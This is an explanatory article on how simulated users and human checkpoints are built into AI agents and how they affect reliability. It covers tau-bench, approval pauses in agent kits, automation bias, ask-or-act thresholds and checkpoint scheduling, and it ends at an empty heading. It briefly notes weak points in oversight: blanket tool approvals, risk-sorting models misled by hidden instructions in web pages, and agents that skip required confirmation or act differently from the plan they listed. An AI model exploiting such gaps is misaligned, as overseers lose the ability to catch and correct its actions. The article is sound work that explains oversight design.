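# Simulated users and human oversight in AI agents: how they are built and what they do for reliability

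## What simulated users and human overseers do in an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing a database or sending a message. People take part in the work agents do for them. A customer may explain what she wants, an employee may answer a question, or a supervisor may stop something that is going wrong. In testing and training, developers often replace these people with a user simulator, a program that plays a human user in conversation with the agent and is usually a language model itself. After release, the agent works with real people, whom companies and lawmakers rely on for human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses this term for the means by which people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an automated system.

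Simulated users and human overseers can both make an AI agent more reliable. Testing with simulated users can expose faults before customers encounter them, and human overseers can catch faults before they do damage.

### One booking, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of test conversations for customer-service agents, includes an example in which a customer asks an airline's agent to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent's model already has the airline's rules and a list of the tools it may use. After her message is added to that text, the model produces either a reply to her or a tool call, which is a request for one action through a tool.

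Here it produces a tool call, which consists of the name of a function that looks up reservations and her booking code. An ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the model's text. She bought a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, but it lets customers cancel any ticket within 24 hours of buying it. So the agent replies that it cannot change the flight, but offers to cancel it and book a new one. She tells it just to cancel. The agent makes another tool call, which changes the reservation's status to cancelled, and tells her the flight is cancelled. The cycle of message, tool call, result and reply repeats until the customer has nothing more to ask.

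The airline's rules require the agent to list the details of any change to a reservation, such as a cancellation, and get an explicit yes from the user before making it. Looking up a reservation changes nothing, so it needs no confirmation. The software does not enforce the rules on cancellation, and the airline warns the agent of this in its instructions. If the model gets the hours wrong when applying those rules, the cancellation still goes through.

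*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides such a system into the model, the software around it (the harness), the environment it acts on, and the delegator, meaning the user or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. In the booking, the harness runs the tool calls and could hold one until someone approves it. The delegator is harder to identify, because the customer wants the flight changed but the airline owns the database and wrote the rules. The agent needs the customer's consent to cancel a flight, but her consent does not permit a cancellation that the rules forbid.

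### The places a person can take

People can set an AI agent's goal, supply facts, approve its actions, interrupt it, and judge the result. A model can fill all of these roles, some more completely than others.

The customer in the example is a simulator. Yao and colleagues give a language model a written instruction, hidden from the agent, with a name, a request and some preferences, and the model writes the customer's messages. Because a person wrote the instruction, the model decides the wording and timing of the messages more than the customer's goal. It fully performs the customer's role of supplying facts. In another task, the instruction is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and to volunteer nothing. The simulator gives the user ID, date and cabin class when the agent asks for them, and it says that it doesn't want to leave before eleven only after the agent has proposed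 two earlier flights.

The same simulator then approves the purchase, first the $255 itinerary and then the split of that price between a travel certificate and a credit card. Developers can also use a model that doesn't play a customer, called an automated reviewer, to allow or block the agent's actions. It replaces the person who would otherwise respond to an approval prompt by allowing or refusing a single proposed action before it runs.

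Simulated customers are less suited to interrupting an agent. Yao and colleagues' simulators can object to a proposal or end the conversation, but they write only after the agent has written to them, and they never see its tool calls. To interrupt a bad cancellation, a model has to read the tool calls as they happen, which is a monitor's role rather than a customer's.

Normally, the customer would judge whether she got what she wanted, and an expert would judge whether the agent followed the airline's rules. Yao and colleagues used a program instead. They wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and the program checks whether the agent reached that state and gave the customer any information she needed. They acknowledge that an agent can pass this check even if it made the right change without first asking for approval. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*,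 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model read whole conversations for breaches such as a skipped identity check. They list this as a limitation of their study because such a judge has reliability problems of its own.

With a human in the loop, an agent pauses at set points until a person answers, approves or corrects. With a human on the loop, the agent runs without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. The question before the cancellation puts the customer in the loop. An airline supervisor who follows many conversations on a screen, and can take over any of them, is on the loop. Usage of these terms varies, and Mitchell and colleagues also count labelling data and giving feedback as human-in-the-loop work. The difference matters most for actions that are hard to undo. The cancellation took a single tool call, so a supervisor who reads about it a moment later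 cannot stop it. For similar reasons, Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control.

### Reliability and capability

Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and varied conditions. Some authors define reliability more narrowly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, limits it to consistency over time and repetition, and treats success under disturbed conditions separately as robustness. Rabanser and colleagues include robustness in reliability, along with consistency, predictability (whether the agent's confidence predicts its results) and safety (how much harm its failures cause).

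An agent can score well on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes without being capable. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that gets every booking wrong therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy did. The reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and close to nil on GAIA, a set of web-browsing and file-handling problems for general assistants. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The results cover only two benchmarks, but they suggest that developers cannot count on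 reliability to improve along with capability.

Two measures put the distinction into numbers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. For independent attempts at a task with success rate *p*, averaged over tasks,

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[p^k\right].$$

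pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one good attempt out of a batch. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because an airline has no such choice: each customer gets one attempt, and a thousand customers may bring the same problem.

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so testers run each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c*. The estimators are

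$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction in the estimator for pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. The fraction for pass@k is the share that contain only failures. The simpler formula (*c*/*n*)^*k* gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average. For example, with a true success rate of 90%, ten trials and *k* = 8, the correct value is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Over many repetitions, the estimator averages 43%, while the simpler formula averages about 55%. An estimate for a single task from one batch of ten trials is still imprecise, because nine successes give 20% and ten give 100%.

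The average success rate does not fix pass^k, because it matters how the failures fall across tasks.

| Success rates across tasks | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Half the tasks at 100%, half at 80% | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten at 100%, the rest at 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The even mix gives (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or about 58%. Tasks that always succeed lose nothing when repeated, which more than makes up for the heavier losses on the others. The difference matters to an overseer because if the same few requests fail every time, the airline can learn which they are and route them to a person, whereas if every request fails one time in ten, somebody has to check them all.

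pass^k also depends on who is on the other side of the conversation. When Yao and colleagues repeat a task, the instruction and the database stay the same, and the attempts differ only because the two models happen to phrase things differently. A simulator that talked the same way every time would make an agent look steadier than real customers would find it.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how people oversee it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it runs unattended. This supports human oversight only to the extent that the reviewer catches the failures.

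### Earlier simulators and earlier supervisors

Simulated users are older than large language models. In the 1990s and 2000s, engineers built voice systems that booked travel or gave tourist information, and they had to decide, for instance, whether the system should confirm each detail of a flight in turn or all of them at the end. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that a program could learn such choices by trial and error, but that the possible conversations far outnumbered the recorded ones and tests with people were slow and expensive. So researchers fitted a model of the user to a small set of recordings and let the system practise on the model.

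Some of these simulators followed handwritten rules and always gave the same answer in the same situation, while others were statistical. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed an early statistical simulator in 1997 that chose the user's next move from the system's last move alone, with probability *P*(user action | system action). Each answer suited the question before it, but the simulated user had no goal and might change destination halfway through the conversation. Later models added a goal. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared three statistical simulators using 697 recorded travel-booking dialogues and found that simple statistics were enough to tell the simulated conversations from the real ones.

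Two years later, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced a lasting simulator design in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (a POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty). Their simulator has a goal and a stack of things still to say. In their example, the user wants a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. When the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack and says it first. The researchers set the simulator's parameters by hand, trained a dialogue system on tens of thousands of simulated conversations, and then tested it with 40 people. Of 160 conversations, 145 ended with a correct venue, so training on a simulated user carried over to real users, at least on this narrow task.

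*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the stack and added a neural network to put each move into words. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still described the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training on simulators. A large language model can do without the stack because it can improvise from an instruction in plain English, but that alone does not narrow the gap.

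Research on people who oversee machines developed separately. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote operation of underwater vehicles, especially supervisory control, in which a person directs a machine that does part of the work by itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

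The best-known account of how that change can go wrong is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire it. Conditions are also likely to be unusual when the machine fails, so an operator whose skills have faded from lack of practice needs to be better than average.

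Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than they can and weighs more factors. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why they should be able to overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her remedies included alarms, regular spells of manual control, and practice on simulators, though she cautioned that unknown faults cannot be simulated. The most successful systems, which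 rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, but some parts fit better than others. A chemical process continues while the operator thinks, whereas a booking agent can wait for an answer with little harm, so there is much less time pressure. A customer approving a cancellation also knows what she wants and is not working a long shift. A supervisor watching many conversations that nearly all go well is much more like Bainbridge's operator, as is a programmer who approves an agent's commands all day.

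People who approve an AI agent's actions can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. They can also develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention when they must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. A model used as the approver does not get tired, but it can be just as uncritical. In one of the shopping tasks that Yao and colleagues describe, the agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer agreed to it without checking its features.

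## How human checkpoints are built, and the theory of when to stop and ask

The airline in the booking example told its agent to get an explicit yes before cancelling a ticket, but nothing in the software stopped the agent from cancelling without one. A checkpoint builds that rule into the program, which pauses the agent at a set point and waits for a human to respond. The engineering is now fairly standard, but deciding where to put checkpoints is harder, and researchers have worked on that since the 1990s.

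### How a run stops and starts again

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, uses a tool that cancels orders as an example. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the harness records the call without running the function. At the end of that turn the run stops, and the developer's application receives a list of the calls awaiting approval and a saved copy of the run's state. The application shows each call to a person. In OpenAI's sample program, the person sees the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments (the details the model filled in), and types yes or no. The application writes the decision into the saved state and resumes the run from there. The function runs if the person approved the call. Otherwise, the model receives a refusal message, whose wording the application can set, and continues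 without the action.

The application can store the state in a file or a database, so no server has to keep running while the agent waits. The reviewer can answer days later, and the resumed work still counts as part of the same run.

Some kits also let the reviewer edit the request. LangChain, which makes the agent-building library LangGraph, describes a pause inside a tool that lets a person approve a call, cancel it or change its arguments before it proceeds. Editing suits a request that is right except for one detail, such as the amount of a refund.

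Restarting after a pause can repeat earlier actions, which is easy to miss. LangGraph divides a program into units called nodes, and after a pause it reruns the interrupted node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If the node created a refund record before asking for approval, it creates a second one when it reruns. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

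Prices, stock and policies can also change during the pause, so LangChain advises reading them again before acting. The airline customer asked to cancel three hours before her time limit ran out. If a supervisor took four hours to approve the request, an agent that didn't recheck her eligibility would cancel a ticket that no longer qualified.

Developers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely by default. Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, then a second reviewer, then a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise directs developers of cybersecurity agents to block an action when its review times out. But blocking can also harm users. For example, a customer with three hours left to cancel loses her refund if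 her request sits in a queue until it expires.

The pause is useful only if the reviewer has enough information to judge the request. A supervisor who sees only the name of a cancellation function and a booking code cannot tell how old the ticket is. AWS lists giving reviewers too little context as a common mistake, and recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the main factors easy to spot.

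### Choosing which actions need a person

The simplest policy is to ask about every action. This gives a person the chance to stop any mistake before it takes effect, but AWS warns that it causes approval fatigue. It also takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In *When Should Users Check?* (Jieyu Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. One said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step had to be checked.

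A person can instead approve a plan once, before the agent starts. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They reason that early errors often come from a badly communicated goal rather than faulty execution. A wrong city in a plan is easy to correct before the agent acts. But approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from departing from it. The most frequent error in the researchers' sessions was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and what it did. In one travel task, the agent's list showed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A reviewer would have approved that plan, and quite possibly the individual action, because the description was correct and the mistake was visible only in the result.

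A third policy sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo. AWS proposes that agents read data without asking, that one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and that payments, deletions and messages to outsiders require stricter approval, sometimes from several people. The sorting can depend on the details of a request as well as its type. In OpenAI's kit, a developer can write a small function that checks the arguments of each call to determine whether it needs approval, so that a $20 refund goes through but a $2,000 refund waits for approval.

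AWS insists that fixed rules, not a language model alone, sort requests by risk. A model that reads the same web page or email as the agent can be misled by the same hidden instructions and mark a dangerous request as harmless. But fixed rules only cover dangers that somebody has foreseen. An agent can also do damage through a series of small changes that each look low-risk.

Reviewers who get tired of repeated requests often want to approve a whole class of them at once. OpenAI lets them approve every use of a tool, whatever its arguments, until the run ends. AWS advises against approving every future use of a tool in this way, but accepts standing approvals for routine work if they cover a specific command or resource and somebody can revoke them. OpenAI's option may be a minor convenience when an agent works for ten minutes, but it removes the reviewer from a large part of a two-day job.

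Finally, the agent can escalate when its confidence is low. This directs the reviewer's time to doubtful cases of any type, and it can catch an ambiguous request that no rule covers. It fails when the agent is confident and wrong. A sensible policy has to combine confidence with risk, because an agent may be 95% sure about both running a web search and deleting a customer's account, but only the deletion is worth a question.

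### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when LookOut should stop and ask. LookOut was a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. LookOut then had to choose whether to go ahead, ask, or leave the user alone.

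Let *G* mean that the user has the goal in question and *A* that the program acts, with ¬ for "not". There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility *u* between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of acting and of not acting are

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G),$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

Both are straight lines in *p*. They cross at a threshold *p*\*, above which acting is better. Setting them equal and solving gives

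$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}, \qquad H = u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G), \quad B = u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G).$$

If the harm of an unwanted action (*H*) is nine times the benefit of a wanted one (*B*), the program should be at least 90% sure that the action is wanted before taking it.

Asking adds a third line, with *D* for dialog: $EU(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than a wanted action that simply happens. The single threshold then splits into two, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting:

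$$p_{\text{ask}} = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)]+[u(D,G)-u(\neg A,G)]},$$

$$p_{\text{act}} = \frac{u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(D,G)]}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers for the airline example, that cancelling a ticket the customer wants cancelled is worth 1, as is leaving alone a ticket she wants to keep. Cancelling a ticket she wants to keep is worth 0, and failing to cancel one she wants cancelled is worth 0.6. A question takes a little of her time, so asking is worth 0.95 either way. The agent should then do nothing if *p*, the probability that she wants to cancel, is below 12.5%, ask if it is between 12.5% and 95%, and cancel without asking only if it is above 95%.

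If the airline could easily restore a ticket, an unwanted cancellation might be worth 0.9 instead of 0, and the threshold for acting would drop from 95% to 50%. This is why it makes sense to sort actions by reversibility. The burden of asking also matters. With the original numbers, if asking were worth only 0.7, it would never be the best choice. The agent should then cancel if the probability that the user wants the cancellation is above 71%, and leave the ticket alone if it is below that.

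The utilities can change from moment to moment. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a user in a hurry loses more if help does not come, which lowers it. A fixed rule such as "ask below 80% confidence" ignores these changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same criticism of current language-model agents. Their agent weighs how much an answer would improve its decision against the effort of answering, so the same level of doubt can justify a question in medical diagnosis but not in a casual game.

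Someone still has to choose the utilities. Users of LookOut could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly, but few people know how bad an unwanted cancellation is on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability also has to be accurate, because the formula can't detect a wrong one. An agent that assigns a 97% probability to being right in cases where it is right 80% of the time will cancel tickets it should have asked about.

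### When to check a long task

Horvitz's thresholds apply to one decision at a time. In a multi-step task, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps, and the longer it goes unnoticed, the more work somebody has to redo. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues modeled when to check such a task, starting from what their eight participants did.

Most agents let users inspect the work only at the end, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. Across 40 trials, participants first confirmed whether the final result was right. In 35 trials they went back through the agent's history to diagnose a problem, and in 33 they told the agent how to correct it. The agent then redid the work from the faulty step. The researchers call this sequence confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, or CDCR.

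Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time still needed after step *i* with the best choice of later checks. If every step takes the same time, the expected time with the next check at *j* is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\left[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\right].$$

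*P*<sub>ok</sub> is the chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, and *P*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects the steps after *i* one by one until reaching it, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The last term is *V*(*m* − 1) because only the steps before the error now count as verified. A program solves the equation backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and stores the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

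The model spaces checks further apart if confirming takes longer, and closer together if diagnosis or redoing work takes longer. It also places more checks where the agent is less reliable. In a simulated 16-step task where steps six to nine were each 75% reliable and the rest at least 90%, it placed more of its checks among those four steps. When all steps were equally reliable, it checked almost every step at 70% reliability or less, and only the end at 99%.

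The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to jump straight to the likely error, and that an error makes every later step wrong until someone fixes it. It also assumes that verifying one step verifies every step before it, and that users recognize a wrong result when they look at it. This last assumption did not always hold in the researchers' own sessions, where participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. In two of these, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, which used the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake.

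The researchers tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agent was simulated, with fixed timings and planted errors copied from real agents' failures. Participants supervised it on shopping, image editing and Overcooked, once with checks at the times the model chose and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

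Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where completion time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones. The average saving in normal use would be smaller than the overall figure, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, between 87.5% and 93% per step, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those. That assumption is based on benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Current agents perform much better, and under the researchers' model, agents need fewer checks as they improve.

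The study also compared the schedule with only one alternative, which had no checks along the way. It shows that some checks are better than none, but not that people benefit from their exact placement. The only evidence on placement comes from simulations in which the researchers scattered checks at random and varied their average number. The model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one in each task, so most of the gain seems to come from getting the number of checks about right.

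### An example with twenty steps

A much simpler calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose an agent has to do 20 steps, each of which takes one minute and is 97% reliable, and each check also takes one minute. If a check finds an error, the agent reruns every step since the previous check until the segment is correct. Unlike in the CDCR model, nobody looks for the faulty step or explains what was wrong.

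A segment of *k* steps takes *k* minutes plus one for the check, and succeeds with probability 0.97^*k*. On average it needs 1/0.97^*k* attempts, so the whole task takes

$$\frac{20}{k}\cdot\frac{k+1}{0.97^k} \text{ minutes}.$$

The agent has a 54% chance of getting all 20 steps right on each attempt, so with one check at the end, the expected time is about 39 minutes. Checking every five steps reduces the expected time to 28 minutes. Checking after every step raises it to 41 minutes, because the checks alone take more than 20. Even the best schedule, a check every five steps, takes about five minutes of the reviewer's time, compared with about two for a single final check.

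If a check takes *c* minutes and each step is correct with probability *q*, the best interval *k* satisfies *k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/(−ln *q*), which here gives a little over five steps. When errors are rare, the interval grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of check time to error rate. Engineers have long used a similar square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its progress in case the machine crashes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derived a version for language-model agents and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula picked the most efficient interval at every level of checking overhead tested, though a program did the checking instead of a person.

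When reliability rises to 99% per step, the best interval between checks becomes about ten steps, and the time saved over a single final check falls from 11 minutes to little more than one. Saving time is then little reason to interrupt the agent, but risk can still be a good one. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of their model include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

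When all the steps are alike, even spacing also helps an inspector work out which step caused a failure. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also studies a process of 20 steps, in which the evidence fades as further steps follow. Checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 reduced the worst-case error in identifying the step by 40 to 47% compared with three checks bunched near the start or end, or placed at random.

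All of this assumes a reviewer who never misses an error. The next table adds a reviewer who catches only half of the faulty segments and never rejects a good one. Any error the reviewer misses stays in the finished work.

| Checks | Expected time, perfect reviewer | Expected time, reviewer who catches half | Share of finished tasks that are correct, reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 39 minutes | 27 minutes | 70% |
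| Every five steps | 28 minutes | 26 minutes | 73% |
| Every step | 41 minutes | 41 minutes | 74% |

The worse reviewer finishes sooner because unnoticed errors don't cause reruns. A company that measured only completion time would see this as an improvement. More frequent checks barely help, since each error still has about the same chance of being missed.

More frequent checks can even hurt if reviewers pay less attention the more often an agent asks. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty segments when checking every five steps, but only 50% when checking every step. Then 88% of tasks would be correct with checks every five steps, and 74% with checks every step. Experiments would have to measure how many errors reviewers really catch, but the arithmetic shows that this rate affects the final result more than the spacing of the checks does.

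The example also overstates the benefit of reruns because it assumes each attempt is independent. An agent that misunderstood the request will probably repeat the mistake, so it needs an explanation from the reviewer rather than another attempt.

### Bounding the errors of an agent that asks

Horvitz's formula needs a reliable probability, but the confidence that language models state is often unreliable. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, addresses this by testing the model's confidence on past cases. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in plain language.

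In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes up to four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and the software keeps those above a cut-off. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

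The cut-off comes from *N* past situations for which people have marked the right action. For each one, the software computes 1 minus the model's score for the right action, so a high number means the model did badly. To keep the failure rate below ε, it sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, called *q̂*. In a new situation, it keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q̂*. With 400 past situations and a permitted failure rate of 15%, *q̂* is the 341st smallest number. If *q̂* were 0.92, the robot would keep every option that scored at least 0.08. It would ask about the bowls if their scores were 0.55 and 0.40, and act if they were 0.95 and 0.03.

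This works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Its number has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of landing among the lowest 341 of 401 positions, and whenever it does, the right action is among the options the robot kept. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. However, the method doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, and a worse model can lead to more requests. Ren and colleagues also ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options labelled D and E. The system still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

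That 85% is an average over many possible sets of past situations, and an unlucky set could give a worse result. Ren and colleagues therefore made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the target held with 99% probability for the set they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past sequence by its worst step and used the resulting cut-off at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task instead of each step separately.

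In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The model was given only some of these preferences. The robot made every choice correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, and at 58% of all steps. A simpler method that matched its success rate asked at 72% of steps.

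The guarantee depends on new situations coming from the same distribution as the past ones. This may hold for a while for a robot in one kitchen, but it will stop holding for an airline's agent once the airline changes its fares or a storm cancels flights, unless somebody collects new examples. Labelling 400 examples took about four hours for the multi-step tasks. The limit on failures is also an average over all tasks, so an agent with a 15% failure rate could still fail most of the rare, dangerous ones.

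KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action. In a kitchen test with real hardware, it chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. A software agent has the same problem when it decides to select July 4th but selects July 9th.

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, which means picking the right option if it is in the set and stopping the robot if it is not. Suppose the robot asks in 67% of cases, as it did in the kitchen, and the person picks wrongly in one in ten of those cases. These errors could add nearly 7 percentage points to the failure rate and lower the guarantee from 85% to about 78%. Ren and colleagues left human error to future work. Later researchers have used conformal prediction with people in other roles. *Multi-Round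 Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes studies in which experts choose from options narrowed down by a model, and others in which the method decides which of several experts should get a case.

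## Benchmark experiments with simulated users

Jieyu Zhou and colleagues needed 48 people to test one schedule of checks. Simulated users are much cheaper. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) paid about 15 cents per conversation when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. At that price, researchers can repeat every task several times, which they must do to measure reliability. Much of this work uses τ-bench, the source of the cancelled booking, or one of its successors.

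### Inside a τ-bench task

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulator plays a customer called Mei Davis. Its hidden instruction gives her name, her postcode and two requests. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

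The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's rules and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Under the rules, it must identify her by email address or by name and postcode, and get an explicit yes before it changes an order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. Returning the bottle saves her $54.04, and the exchange saves her $41.64. The agent should tell her both figures, and she should pick the return.

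After each reply from the agent, the simulator receives the conversation so far and writes Mei's next message. When her business is finished, the simulator writes an agreed stop marker, and the software ends the conversation. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and replies.

A program then compares the final database with the expected one, in which the only change is that the bottle has been returned and refunded to her credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can word its replies freely and look up any number of records, but it fails if it returns the bottle without mentioning what the exchange would have saved, or if it rounds the refund to $54.

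This kind of grading works only if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity, repeating this until they found none. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never completed. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with only a GPT-4 Turbo agent may have biased the tasks. The procedure is also better at finding impossible tasks than tasks whose expected answer is wrong but easy to reach.

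### The results in 2024

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, completing 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its chance of completing a retail task eight times out of eight, a measure called pass^8, was below 25%.

In a separate run of the retail tasks, GPT-4o failed 40 times. Yao and colleagues traced four of these failures to mistakes in the customer's instruction and 36 to the agent. In just over half of the 36, the agent put a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action, often because it misunderstood a rule, and in the rest it left part of the request undone.

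The airline tasks depend more on the written rules than the retail tasks do. When the researchers removed the rules from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks. An agent can apparently handle most of the retail tasks with common sense, but the airline's rules on baggage, fares and refunds are too arbitrary to guess.

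### Customers who can act

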